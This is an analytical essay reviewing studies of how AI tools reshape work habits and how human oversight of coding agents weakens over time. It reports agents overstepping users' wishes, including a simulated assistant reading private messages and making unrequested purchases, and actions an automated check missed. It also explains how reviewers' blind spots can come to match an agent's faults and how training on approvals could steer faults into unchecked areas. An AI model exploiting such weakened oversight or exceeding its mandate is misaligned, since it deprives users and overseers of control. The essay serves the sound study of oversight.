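If expectations hold a routine in place, giving an AI to a few members of a team should change what they do alone more than what they do together. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that fits this prediction. Microsoft, where several of the researchers work, ran it with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half of the 7,137 workers got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool built into the programs they already used for email, documents and video meetings. The researchers used records from those programs to measure how people spent their time over six months.

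Before the experiment, the workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by an estimated 1.3 hours, averaged over everyone who was offered the tool, including the 10 percent who never used it (the intent-to-treat estimate). For people who became regular users because of the offer, using Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. In an earlier version of the paper, based on 6,000 workers, Dillon and colleagues estimated these savings at 1.4 and 3 hours.

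The larger figure depends on an assumption. The calculation credits the whole saving to the extra regular users whom the offer created, who must have made up roughly

1.3 / 3.6 ≈ 0.36

or 36 percent of the workers. If occasional users saved time too, the regular users saved less than 3.6 hours.

Workers used Copilot more in video meetings than anywhere else, often to summarize the discussion or list follow-up tasks. Yet their meeting time hardly changed from the earlier 5.2 hours a week. Among regular users it rose by an estimated 11 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 2 minutes less to 24 minutes more, so any reduction was probably tiny. Workers with Copilot joined meetings late or left early slightly more often, by about half a percentage point, but a person can decide to do that alone.

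Dillon and colleagues think coordination explains the contrast. Anyone can change how they handle their own inbox, but shortening a meeting takes the agreement of the people in it, and the median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot. Another possibility is that people chose to do more in meetings once meetings worked better, so the time added canceled out the time saved. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the experiment, gives the example of holding more brainstorming sessions. But people kept attending much the same kinds of meetings as before, which counts against this explanation.

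To test the role of coordination more directly, the researchers split workers into two halves by how many of their close colleagues had Copilot. Meeting time did not differ significantly between the halves. But even in the half with more such colleagues, only 37 percent of close colleagues had Copilot on average. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI can change a pattern that one person controls, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a whole team gets one.

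The study also can't show whether habits last without the tool, because the researchers never took Copilot away. The email saving appeared within the first month, so it probably came mostly from Copilot doing some of the reading and drafting, and would disappear without it. Regular users also handled their email in fewer sessions, which opened up almost four hours a week of uninterrupted time, and they could keep doing that without AI.

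### When one person's change makes work for others

Larger changes appeared at a company where everyone could use AI. Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They watched people at work two days a week, followed the company's internal messages and conducted more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

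Employees took on work that had belonged to others. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. People also sent prompts during lunch, in meetings or just before leaving their desks, and work spread into evenings and early mornings. Some said that prompting during breaks had become habitual, although the study did not test whether it was a habit in the strict sense.

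A team's routines can change without anyone agreeing to change them, because colleagues have to deal with the results when one person starts doing something new, such as a designer writing code. Engineers at the company spent more time correcting and finishing AI-assisted code and coaching the people who had produced it. Expectations of speed also rose. According to Ranganathan and Ye, people felt more pressure because of what they saw others getting done, often without any explicit demand.

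This evidence is weaker than Microsoft's, because it comes from one company with no comparison group. The researchers' article gives no measurements of working hours, which a busy year or a tight deadline could also have lengthened. The employees still had the AI when the study ended. If they lost it, the designers would probably stop writing code, since they had relied on the AI for knowledge they lacked. The pressure to work fast might last longer, because it comes from colleagues who have grown used to the pace.

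### What people pass on to each other

A pattern that someone learns with an AI can become a team's pattern only if that person brings it to colleagues. This is easy to track through language. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, had 97 people answer customer complaints with help from ChatGPT. The researchers had instructed it to offer some participants warm, sympathetic draft replies and others formal ones that stressed company guidelines. Each participant then spent about five minutes telling an interviewer how a team should handle such complaints.

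Participants would have repeated some of ChatGPT's words anyway because they were discussing the same complaints. The researchers therefore compared what each person said with the words that person had seen from ChatGPT and with the words someone in the other group had seen. On average, each utterance contained 3.00 words from the person's own sessions and 2.79 from the other person's. The difference is statistically significant but small, about one extra word in every five utterances. The paper estimates roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, which seems inconsistent with those averages.

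In a second experiment, 20 teams spent 40 minutes on a puzzle while an AI voice played recorded hints. Teams tended to adopt the AI's names for parts of the puzzle, although 77 percent of participants did not consider it a member of the team. When its hints were useless, teams resisted its words for the central parts but still picked up those for minor details. Riedl and colleagues describe such effects as durable, but the interviews came right after the work with ChatGPT, and the puzzle teams had the AI present throughout.

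Changes in language also appear far beyond single teams. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reviewed 740,249 hours of content and found people using words common in ChatGPT's output, such as "delve" and "meticulous," more often in everyday conversation. Some speakers may have learned these words from other people, so the words could stay in use without the AI, but nobody can check this while ChatGPT is still widely used.

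People's willingness to cooperate with one partner can also carry over to the next. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 adults in the United States. Participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect. They played ten rounds with a partner whom the researchers described as either a bot or a person, but the partner was always a simple program that cooperated every time, defected every time, chose at random, or copied the participant's last move (tit for tat). Everyone then played ten rounds with a new partner, who really was a person.

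People who believed they had played with a bot cooperated less with the next person. In the second experiment, their odds of cooperating were 26 percent lower, which would reduce a 60 percent chance to about 53 percent. Lower empathy toward bots seemed to explain part of this drop. The first partner's strategy also influenced how people played with the next person, about as strongly whether they believed that first partner was a bot or a human.

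How long a cooperative partner's influence lasted seems to have depended on whether the next partner had played against the same strategy. In the first experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people who had. Those who had played against tit for tat cooperated more than those whose partner had chosen at random, for all ten rounds. In the second experiment, the new partner could have played against any of the strategies, and the extra cooperation was gone by about the fifth round. The effect of a partner who always defected took a few rounds to appear in both experiments, and then lasted.

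Cooperation lasted longer when both people had learned it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one experiment or the other, so something else may explain the difference, and ten rounds of a game is a very short time. Even so, this is the closest these studies come to showing that a pattern learned from a machine lasts longer when colleagues share it.

Shared routines can also become individual habits. *The Microevolution of Routines* describes an experiment in which three-person groups developed ways of solving problems, and members kept using them when they made decisions individually, more so if the group had a strong sense of identity. No AI took part, but the result suggests that people could retain some of what they learn as a team after the team breaks up.

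### Would a shared routine last longer?

Shared routines are probably harder for an AI to change than personal habits, and also harder to change back. One worker with Copilot can't shorten a meeting if the others expect it to last an hour. If the whole team got used to half-hour meetings, that expectation would keep them short. So the small changes in Dillon's experiment don't show that a shared routine would quickly revert once an AI had changed it.

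Whether a routine would survive without the AI depends largely on whether the AI performs one of the steps. The Monday team's routine would break if the AI disappeared, because nobody would post the list. The team would have to decide who takes notes, and might reconsider the whole meeting. Half-hour meetings need no AI, so they could continue, and new employees would learn from their colleagues to expect them. A routine like that could outlast everyone who had worked with the AI. This is a guess based on how routines work among people, since none of these studies took an AI away from a whole team and followed what happened.

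An experiment could test whether colleagues' expectations make these patterns last by giving an AI to every member of some teams, only a few members of others, and nobody in the rest. After six months or more, the researchers would withdraw the AI and keep recording meeting lengths, reply times and who does which tasks. If expectations do make patterns last, the teams where everyone had the AI should keep a larger share of whatever had changed. The researchers could also move some people into teams that had never had the AI. People who drop the pattern there, while their old team continues it, were probably following colleagues' expectations, whereas those who keep it have either formed a habit or decided that it works better.

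To rule out the last possibility, the researchers would need a routine that stops being useful once the AI is removed. For example, a team might have learned to write its weekly updates in a rigid format because the AI could not read them otherwise. If the members all know the AI is gone and find the format a nuisance, but still use it three months later because everyone else does, then the shared routine has outlasted its purpose.

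## Do people who review an AI's work check it less over time?

Code review is a team routine that leaves a public record. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, people propose a change to a project by opening a pull request, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. Coding agents now open many pull requests too. Each review shows the reviewer's name and the date, so researchers can follow the same person from their first review of an agent's work to their fiftieth.

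### Four hundred reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by agents. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months, ending in July 2025, so the agents were much older than the ones in use today. The researchers compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half and found that approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent of reviews.

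About 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so, and 20 percent did not change. The typical reviewer had written 17 reviews, so one extra approval in either half of those reviews would raise the approval rate for that half by about 12 points. Many of the individual changes are probably due to chance, but chance alone should produce about as many decreases as increases.

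Most of the reviews that weren't approvals only commented on the work, so an approval rate of 30 percent doesn't mean that reviewers rejected most of it. In the first tenth of people's reviews, 27.9 percent were approvals, 11.2 percent asked for changes, and about 61 percent only commented. In the last tenth, the figures were 42.4, 5.6 and 52 percent. A pull request can get several reviews before anyone accepts it. If a reviewer comments twice and then approves, one review in three is an approval, and with one fewer comment it would be one in two. Some of the rise may therefore come from shorter discussions that end in the same decision.

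The comparison of halves is safer than the 14.5-point gap between the first and last tenths, which Yu and colleagues give more prominence. It compares each reviewer with their own earlier record, whereas the tenths pool everyone's reviews, so the busiest people count most and may be more heavily represented in some tenths than in others. The 52 people with 50 or more reviews wrote at least 2,600 of the total. The 14.5-point gap also compares only the two ends of a gradual rise. The first five tenths average 29.3 percent and the last five average 36.7, a gap of 7.4 points, which is close to the 6.7 from the halves. The two comparisons therefore show much the same trend, and the 14.5-point gap overstates how much a reviewer changed between the earlier and later parts of their record.

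Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code. The average fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last, a drop of 22 percent. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up with the same 400 people, found no sign that the remaining comments had become lazier. The comments were as long as before, at about 17.5 words, and reviewers were about as likely to use them to mention particular pieces of code and to request particular changes.

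In the same projects, approvals of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7 percent of reviews in January to 41.7 percent in July, while approvals of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers did not simply become easier on everyone. This comparison is weaker than the one between halves because it compares months rather than following individual reviewers, and Yu, Liu and Zhang describe the trend for human work as having no clear direction. People may also have been giving the easy jobs to agents, which would have made the human work harder to approve.

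### Habituation or calibrated trust

Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation. Habituation means responding less to something after encountering it repeatedly, as when people stop reading a familiar warning. A reviewer who has seen fifty decent pull requests from an agent may check the next one less carefully. But approvals would also rise if reviewers had correctly learned that most of an agent's work is sound, or if the work itself had improved.

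Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a general case for the more worrying explanation in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They draw on decades of research in which people who supervised reliable machines lost skill and lost track of what the machine was doing, to argue that long use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight needs. But checking less is a fault only if people now check less than they should. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a way to calculate how often people in a flight simulation should look at an automated task. By that standard, people with very reliable automation monitored it inefficiently at first and became more efficient with time.

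The main evidence for habituation in code review is that reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate stayed about the same wrote roughly as many as before. Yu and colleagues argue that people who had merely come to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as deeply. This isn't convincing, because comments mostly show what a reviewer found, not how hard they looked. If the agent's code improved, a fully attentive reviewer would also comment less and approve more. Reviewers whose trust is well-founded also have good reason to inspect less.

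The waiting times are also inconclusive. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which seems odd if reviewers were approving on reflex. But those hours include nights, meetings and the reviewer's other work. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had built up a backlog, so pull requests waited longer and then got less reading. However, they did not measure reading time, and reviewers could equally have been setting aside time to read carefully.

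The agents also changed during 2025 as their companies released updates, and Yu and colleagues have no measure of whether the code got better. They found that the number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the date did, which suggests that the reviewers changed more than the agents. But each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and the two are hard to separate in a record of 17 reviews. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approvals rose by 9 to 10 points for each of Codex, Copilot and Devin. A single agent getting better can't explain all three increases, though all three agents may have improved.

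### Why approval rates cannot decide

Suppose that a share q of an agent's work is faulty, that a reviewer catches a share d of the faults, and that the reviewer wrongly rejects a share f of the sound work. The share of all work that the reviewer approves is

(1 − q)(1 − f) + q(1 − d)

The first term is sound work that gets through, and the second is faults that the reviewer misses. The table gives four examples.

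| Situation | Faulty work | Faults caught | Sound work rejected | Approved | Missed faults, as a share of all work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 5% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| The agent improves | 2% | 80% | 5% | 93.5% | 0.4% |
| Checking weakens | 10% | 30% | 2% | 95.2% | 7.0% |
| Both happen | 2% | 30% | 2% | 97.4% | 1.4% |

A manager who saw only the approval rates would have trouble telling whether the agent had improved or the reviewer had become less careful. If the agent improves and the reviewer stays as careful as before, approvals rise by six points and missed faults fall to a fifth of what they were. If the reviewer becomes less careful instead, approvals rise by nearly eight points and missed faults more than triple. If the less careful reviewer caught 47 percent of faults instead of 30, both reviewers would approve 93.5 percent of the work, but the less careful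 one would miss 13 times as many faults.

To tell the cases apart, someone has to know which items were faulty. One way is to record faults found after the reviewer has approved the work. Another is to plant faults and count how many the reviewer catches.

The last row of the table shows why it helps to have both measures. The reviewer's catch rate has dropped from 80 to 30 percent, but fewer faults get through than at the start because the agent makes so few. This drop would show up with planted faults but not in a count of faults discovered later, and it would matter a great deal if the agent suddenly got worse.

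Even planted faults can show that checking has weakened but not why. Reading every item stops being worth the time once faults are rare enough, as in the earlier example of the developer and her unread drafts. A reviewer in the last row might have decided to read less for that reason, or might have stopped reading without noticing.

### Faults that come to light later

Two studies have followed agents' pull requests after projects accepted them, using the same public dataset as Yu and colleagues. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later changes that repaired faults the pull requests had introduced. An AI model did most of the classifying, and it agreed with a human labeler about as well as two human labelers agreed with each other. Of 4,505 accepted pull requests from agents, 4.5 percent needed such a repair within 30 days. Within the same projects,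 over the same period, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often programmers undid a change within 90 days. The rate was 11.5 percent for work by people, 6.1 percent for Codex, 12.5 percent for Copilot and 14.5 percent for Devin. The difference between Copilot and people could easily be due to chance. The rates are approximate because they count later changes to the same file that programmers labeled as reverts, and some of those may have undone a different change.

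In the study by Yu and colleagues, approvals rose most for Copilot, by 9.1 points, and by only 1.8 for Codex. If reviewers were simply learning how good each agent was, one might expect the largest rise for Codex, whose accepted work programmers undid least often. But only 51 reviewers contributed to the Codex figure, and its confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 9.6, so the true rises for the two agents may not differ.

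Neither of these studies sorts the faults by how experienced the reviewer was, which the question requires. Many of the faults may also have gone unreviewed, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61 percent of agents' pull requests have no recorded review by a person. When projects accepted them, pull requests that later needed a repair looked nearly the same as those that didn't, so a reviewer would have had few outward signs of a fault.

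The missing analysis seems feasible. The 400 reviewers approved roughly 1,700 pull requests in the earlier half of their reviews and 2,100 in the later half. If 4.5 percent of each group needed a repair, researchers would find about 77 repairs among the early approvals and 95 among the late ones. With those numbers, researchers could clearly detect a doubling of the later rate, but not a rise of one percentage point. Yu, Liu and Zhang call the rate of faults found after acceptance the cleanest test, but their data did not include it.

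### Planted faults at the approval prompt

Approval prompts provide even less evidence of how carefully people check than pull requests do, because a user's only recorded response is usually yes or no. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent accept 97 percent of prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent. Users would accept 97 percent if they checked perfectly and 3 percent of commands deserved refusal, but also if they read nothing and refused 3 percent at random.

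Anthropic contrasts this with how users respond when the agent presents a plan for approval before starting work. Users reject 39 percent of those plans, so they don't accept everything the agent proposes. But a plan has many parts that someone might want to change, and the user may have left much of it open when describing the task. A prompt concerns one step, often a routine one such as running the tests. Even a careful user would reject far more plans than prompts, so the contrast alone isn't good evidence that people have stopped reading prompts.

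Anthropic's test with planted faults is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though accepting it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most of the prompts with the check.

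Testers refused a planted dangerous command about 17 percent of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence so far that people check an AI's actions less as they see more prompts. The planted commands were dangerous whenever they appeared, so the drop can't be explained by the agent improving.

However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, and may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when each tester would see the command. Unless it chose at random, some of the drop could reflect who was left to test late in a session.

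Repetition also can't be the main reason the testers did so badly. Even early in a session, about 83 percent of them accepted a dangerous command. If everyone had performed at that early level, the overall catch rate would have been 17 percent instead of 13.6 percent. Some testers may already have had a habit of accepting such prompts in their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have seen no reason to worry.

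A bad command would not have harmed the participants, because they were working in an environment that Anthropic had set up for the study, not on their own projects. Developers protecting their own files might refuse more often. The participants also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful or just keener to finish the coding. Anthropic had a stake in the results too, since it published them to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The check seems less impressive on real cases. Anthropic reports in the earlier post that the check missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what a user wanted.

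People can do much better than those testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action refused about 60 percent of those seven. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most of them allowed and many people would consider helpful. Excluding the call, they refused about 68 percent.

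The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain the gap. Yan described each action in plain language, and the session lasted about 11 minutes. Perhaps more importantly, 39 percent of the actions were ones a user might want to refuse, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. This difference would fit what Bouton found in rats. But nobody has run Yan's task with a single bad action in a hundred, so the rarity of bad actions is only one plausible explanation.

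In another of Yan's groups, a program handled eight routine actions, so people saw ten prompts instead of 18. They refused 54 percent of the excessive actions, no more than the people who saw all 18 prompts. So cutting the number of prompts did not make people check the rest more closely, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

### What makes people look again

A reviewer with calibrated trust should check more closely after learning that the agent has made mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a fault. The instructions had warned everyone that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

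In the first three tasks, participants found and fixed 10 of 36 such faults (28 percent). The researchers then showed them how their solutions had performed, and in the next three tasks participants fixed 18 of 35 (51 percent). They seem to have adjusted their checking in response to evidence about the agent, as calibrated trust requires, although practice with the tasks may also have helped. Anthropic's testers got worse over time instead, and as far as Anthropic reports, they never learned what they had missed.

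Participants were poor judges of whether they had checked enough. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed a fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence barely fell after they saw their results. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, so time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether they had checked enough.

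In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. When the next task contained a hidden fault, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. If that pattern is real, people become more watchful after an obvious failure and relax again after one success. One good result is very little evidence about an agent, so this would be poor calibration. The change would also happen far too quickly for a habit to form. But only six people contributed to those 11 cases, and some tasks were much harder than others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but the study needs to be repeated with a larger group.

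People who regularly gave agents long tasks in their own work were no better or worse at finding the hidden faults than people who rarely did. If months of working with agents had greatly weakened their checking, they should have done worse. With 36 participants, though, only a large difference would have shown up, and people who delegate a lot may have started as stronger programmers.

### Doing without the prompts

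Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced users of its coding agent let it run without manual approval more often, but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users at 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions stopped the agent while it was working in about 5 percent of turns, a turn being one stretch of work between a user's messages. More experienced users did so in about 9 percent.

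Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise. They let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, while beginners approve each step. This is a fair reading, and fewer approvals need not mean less oversight. Turning off the approval prompts is also a deliberate choice.

But the extra interruptions don't show that these users watch closely. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt. Once the prompts are off, interrupting is the only way to stop it, so interruptions should become more common even if people pay no more attention than before. Not every interruption catches a mistake, either. According to Anthropic, users supplied missing information or corrections in 32 percent of interruptions, and in 17 percent they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other times, they had all the help they needed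 or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which would need more intervention.

The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. Anthropic included only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and published its results on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who rely on an agent that heavily may have been more willing to let it run from the beginning, so the difference between 20 and 40 percent may overstate how much any one person changed. The prompts are also on by default, and some beginners may take a while to find the setting that turns them off.

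### How programmers explain it

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about their use of AI agents and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about approval prompts. A third of those 107 said they had become less careful about prompts over time. Just under half said they read the prompts carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default.

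Some of the respondents' answers describe calibrated trust. About 32 percent said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, and 77 percent said they paid more attention when it asked to change or delete something or to gain more privileges. That would be a sensible way to divide limited attention, but people may not do it in practice. Most of Anthropic's testers accepted an obviously dangerous command. These were different people in an artificial setting, but the gap between 77 percent and 13.6 percent is large enough to cast doubt on the survey answers.

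Other answers sound like habituation. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept "asking for similar permissions" and stopped caring. Another said they often approved without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn the makers of these tools not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve out of habit, tiredness or a need to meet a deadline. They also suspect that more than a third of people have become less careful, because people may not notice the change in themselves.

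Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews with 12 regular AI users support that suspicion. Some had deliberately decided that a task didn't deserve a close check. One said they stopped examining the agent's work once they knew it was doing a good job. But another said that when they were busy, they might not even realize they had stopped thinking about the work. A third didn't notice they had stopped until the AI cited an article that did not exist.

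Both explanations can be true of the same person. In Salerno and colleagues' study, the interviewee who stopped caring about similar requests also reported paying less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times. The agent's good work gave this person a reason to relax, and it also produced the run of similar prompts that made them stop reading. Reviewers may find it hard to tell which is making them check less until the agent gets worse.

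## Is a check weaker when the AI shaped the checker's routine?

A reviewer who reads less of an agent's work can still catch most of its faults, as long as the parts she skips are usually fine. If she has learned to skip the parts where the agent tends to go wrong, she will miss most of them. One argument holds that working with an AI can push people toward the worse outcome. It has five steps:

1. A check adds safety to the extent that its failures are independent of the failures it should catch.
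2. An overseer's routine decides what gets looked at.
3. The AI's way of working supplies the cues from which that routine forms.
4. The overseer's blind spots can therefore come to match the AI's faults.
5. Automatic behavior is hard to notice from the inside, so the overseer may not find out.

The claim about independence follows from basic probability, and some evidence suggests that people miss things they aren't paying attention to and misjudge how well they have checked. The claim that an AI's cues give overseers a lasting routine is an inference from research on habits and steering. Researchers have found that people's errors become more like an AI's, but mostly while the AI was still helping them.

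### Why a check should fail in different places

Engineers worked out the arithmetic well before there were coding agents. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied breast cancer screening, where a specialist called a reader examines X-rays and a computer marks suspicious areas. The signs of a cancer go unnoticed only if the computer and the reader both miss them. The probability of that is

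P(both miss) = P(computer misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the reader tends to miss the same cancers as the computer, negative if each tends to find what the other misses, and zero if their misses are unrelated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same formula to software, where a fault gets through if the AI introduces it and the reviewer misses it.

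Failures are rarely independent. Ghanem describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which people working separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Similarly, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the breast lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. An overseer and an AI can therefore share blind spots even if they have never worked together. The argument holds only if working together increases this overlap.

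### The cost of skimming in the wrong place

Suppose an agent makes 500 changes to a program. Each change has two parts of equal length, the code and the settings that control how it runs. Together, the changes contain 100 faults, 80 in the settings and 20 in the code. The reviewer has time to read one part of each change closely and skim the other. She catches 90 percent of the faults in the parts she reads closely and 10 percent in the parts she skims.

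| What she reads closely | Missed in settings | Missed in code | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part, at random | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| The code | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| The settings | 8 | 18 | 26 |

She spends the same time reading in every row, but misses almost three times as many faults when she skims the settings as when she skims the code. In the formula, a part has a 10 percent chance of containing a fault, and her average chance of missing one is 50 percent, which gives 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, or 50 missed faults in 1,000 parts. The covariance is +0.024 if she skims the settings, which raises the total to 74, and −0.024 if she skims the code, which lowers it to 26.

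A test with planted faults could fail to detect this difference. If a manager planted faults evenly across the code and the settings, the reviewer would catch half of them in every row. Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the AI's own faults that the reviewer misses by the share she misses of faults planted independently of the AI. This ratio is 1 if her attention is unrelated to where the AI errs. It is 0.74 / 0.50 = 1.48 if she skims the settings, and 0.52 if she reads them closely.

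### How the blind spots could come to match

A reviewer may learn to skim the part with the most faults because the agent's own account of its work guides her reading. Many agents finish with a summary of what they changed. If the agent gave little thought to the settings, it will probably write little about them in the summary. A reviewer who follows the summary will then skim the settings and spend her attention on the work the agent did carefully. The summary appears in the same place every time and is usually accurate, which makes it a good cue for a habit.

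She is also checking the work against the agent's description of it rather than the original request. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar criticism of AI systems that review code without a written specification. Using a different company's AI as the reviewer makes shared errors less likely, but that AI still can't tell what the code was meant to do.

The marks in breast screening guide attention in much the same way. According to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers overlook some cancers and notice but dismiss others. The marks draw readers' attention to places they might have overlooked. But the computer leaves some cancers unmarked, and a reader who has come to rely on the marks may look less closely at unmarked areas.

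In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers X-rays of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The computer had failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers correctly, a much worse record than usual, and the researchers tried to keep readers from noticing this. On average, readers asked for further tests in only 52 percent of the cancer cases. Another 19 readers saw the same images without marks and did significantly better. The gap was widest for the cancers that the computer failed to mark.

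Alberdi and colleagues added the second group only after the first group's surprising results, so they could not assign readers at random, and the groups may have differed in skill. Everyone in the first group had used the tool in an earlier trial, where it missed only about three cancers in ten, and they may have learned to rely on its marks then. But 11 of the 19 readers in the second group had been in that trial too, and the researchers did not test for learning.

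A much larger study found a similar pattern with recent AI models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them typical of oversight work, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. People answered some questions alone. For others, they saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order, each with a short reason. The researchers took the most common answer among three people.

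Help from Sonnet barely changed people's overall accuracy, which went from 62.5 to 61.7 percent. But their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent on the questions Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, and rose by 7.3 points on the rest. A different kind of help from Google's Gemini had a similar effect. Accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent where Gemini was wrong and rose by 11.5 points where it was right.

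Sonnet was wrong on 34.7 percent of questions. When people worked without help, they and Sonnet were both wrong on about 22 percent, compared with the 13 percent expected if their errors were unrelated. With help, both were wrong on about 28 percent, while the expected figure was still 13. The estimated covariance of their errors therefore grew from about 9 percentage points to 14. People's overall accuracy barely changed, so tracking it alone would not have revealed this increase.

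Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the difference. The help was also on the screen when people answered, so it could have influenced them even if they had formed no habit. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, people kept repeating an AI's mistakes after they stopped having its help, but they had probably learned a mistaken rule, not a routine for where to look. None of these studies took people who had worked with an AI for months and compared their blind spots with that AI's faults.

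### Would the reviewer notice?

People are unreliable judges of how well they check. The programmers in Dissanayake's study were usually confident about code in which they had missed a fault. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Strigini and colleagues worried that readers told to examine an X-ray before looking at the computer's marks might drift into looking at both together, "perhaps unconsciously," but did not measure whether this happened.

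Keeping careful records might not help either. In the example, a reviewer who skims the settings finds 8 faults there and 18 in the code, although the settings contain four times as many faults as the code. Her records make the code look riskier, which gives her a reason to keep reading it closely and skimming the settings. She will learn otherwise only if the missed faults turn up later or if she sometimes reads the settings closely.

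### When approvals become training data

Companies also use people's judgments to train AI. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate an AI's outputs, and training makes the AI more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If a company also trains an agent on approvals from the people who oversee it, a change in how they check its work can change how the agent behaves.

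This can happen even if the agent gains nothing by influencing anyone. Suppose the agent starts with 50 faults in the code and 50 in the settings, and earns one point for each part the reviewer approves. The reviewer reads the code more closely than the settings, so a fault in the code loses the agent 0.9 points on average, while a fault in the settings loses it 0.1. Training therefore gives the agent nine times as strong an incentive to avoid a fault in the code.

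If training removes 40 of the code faults and none of the others, she misses 1 + 45 = 46 of the remaining 60 faults, slightly fewer than the 50 of 100 she missed before. But her catch rate drops from 50 to 23 percent, even though her routine has not changed, because most of the remaining faults are in the part she skims.

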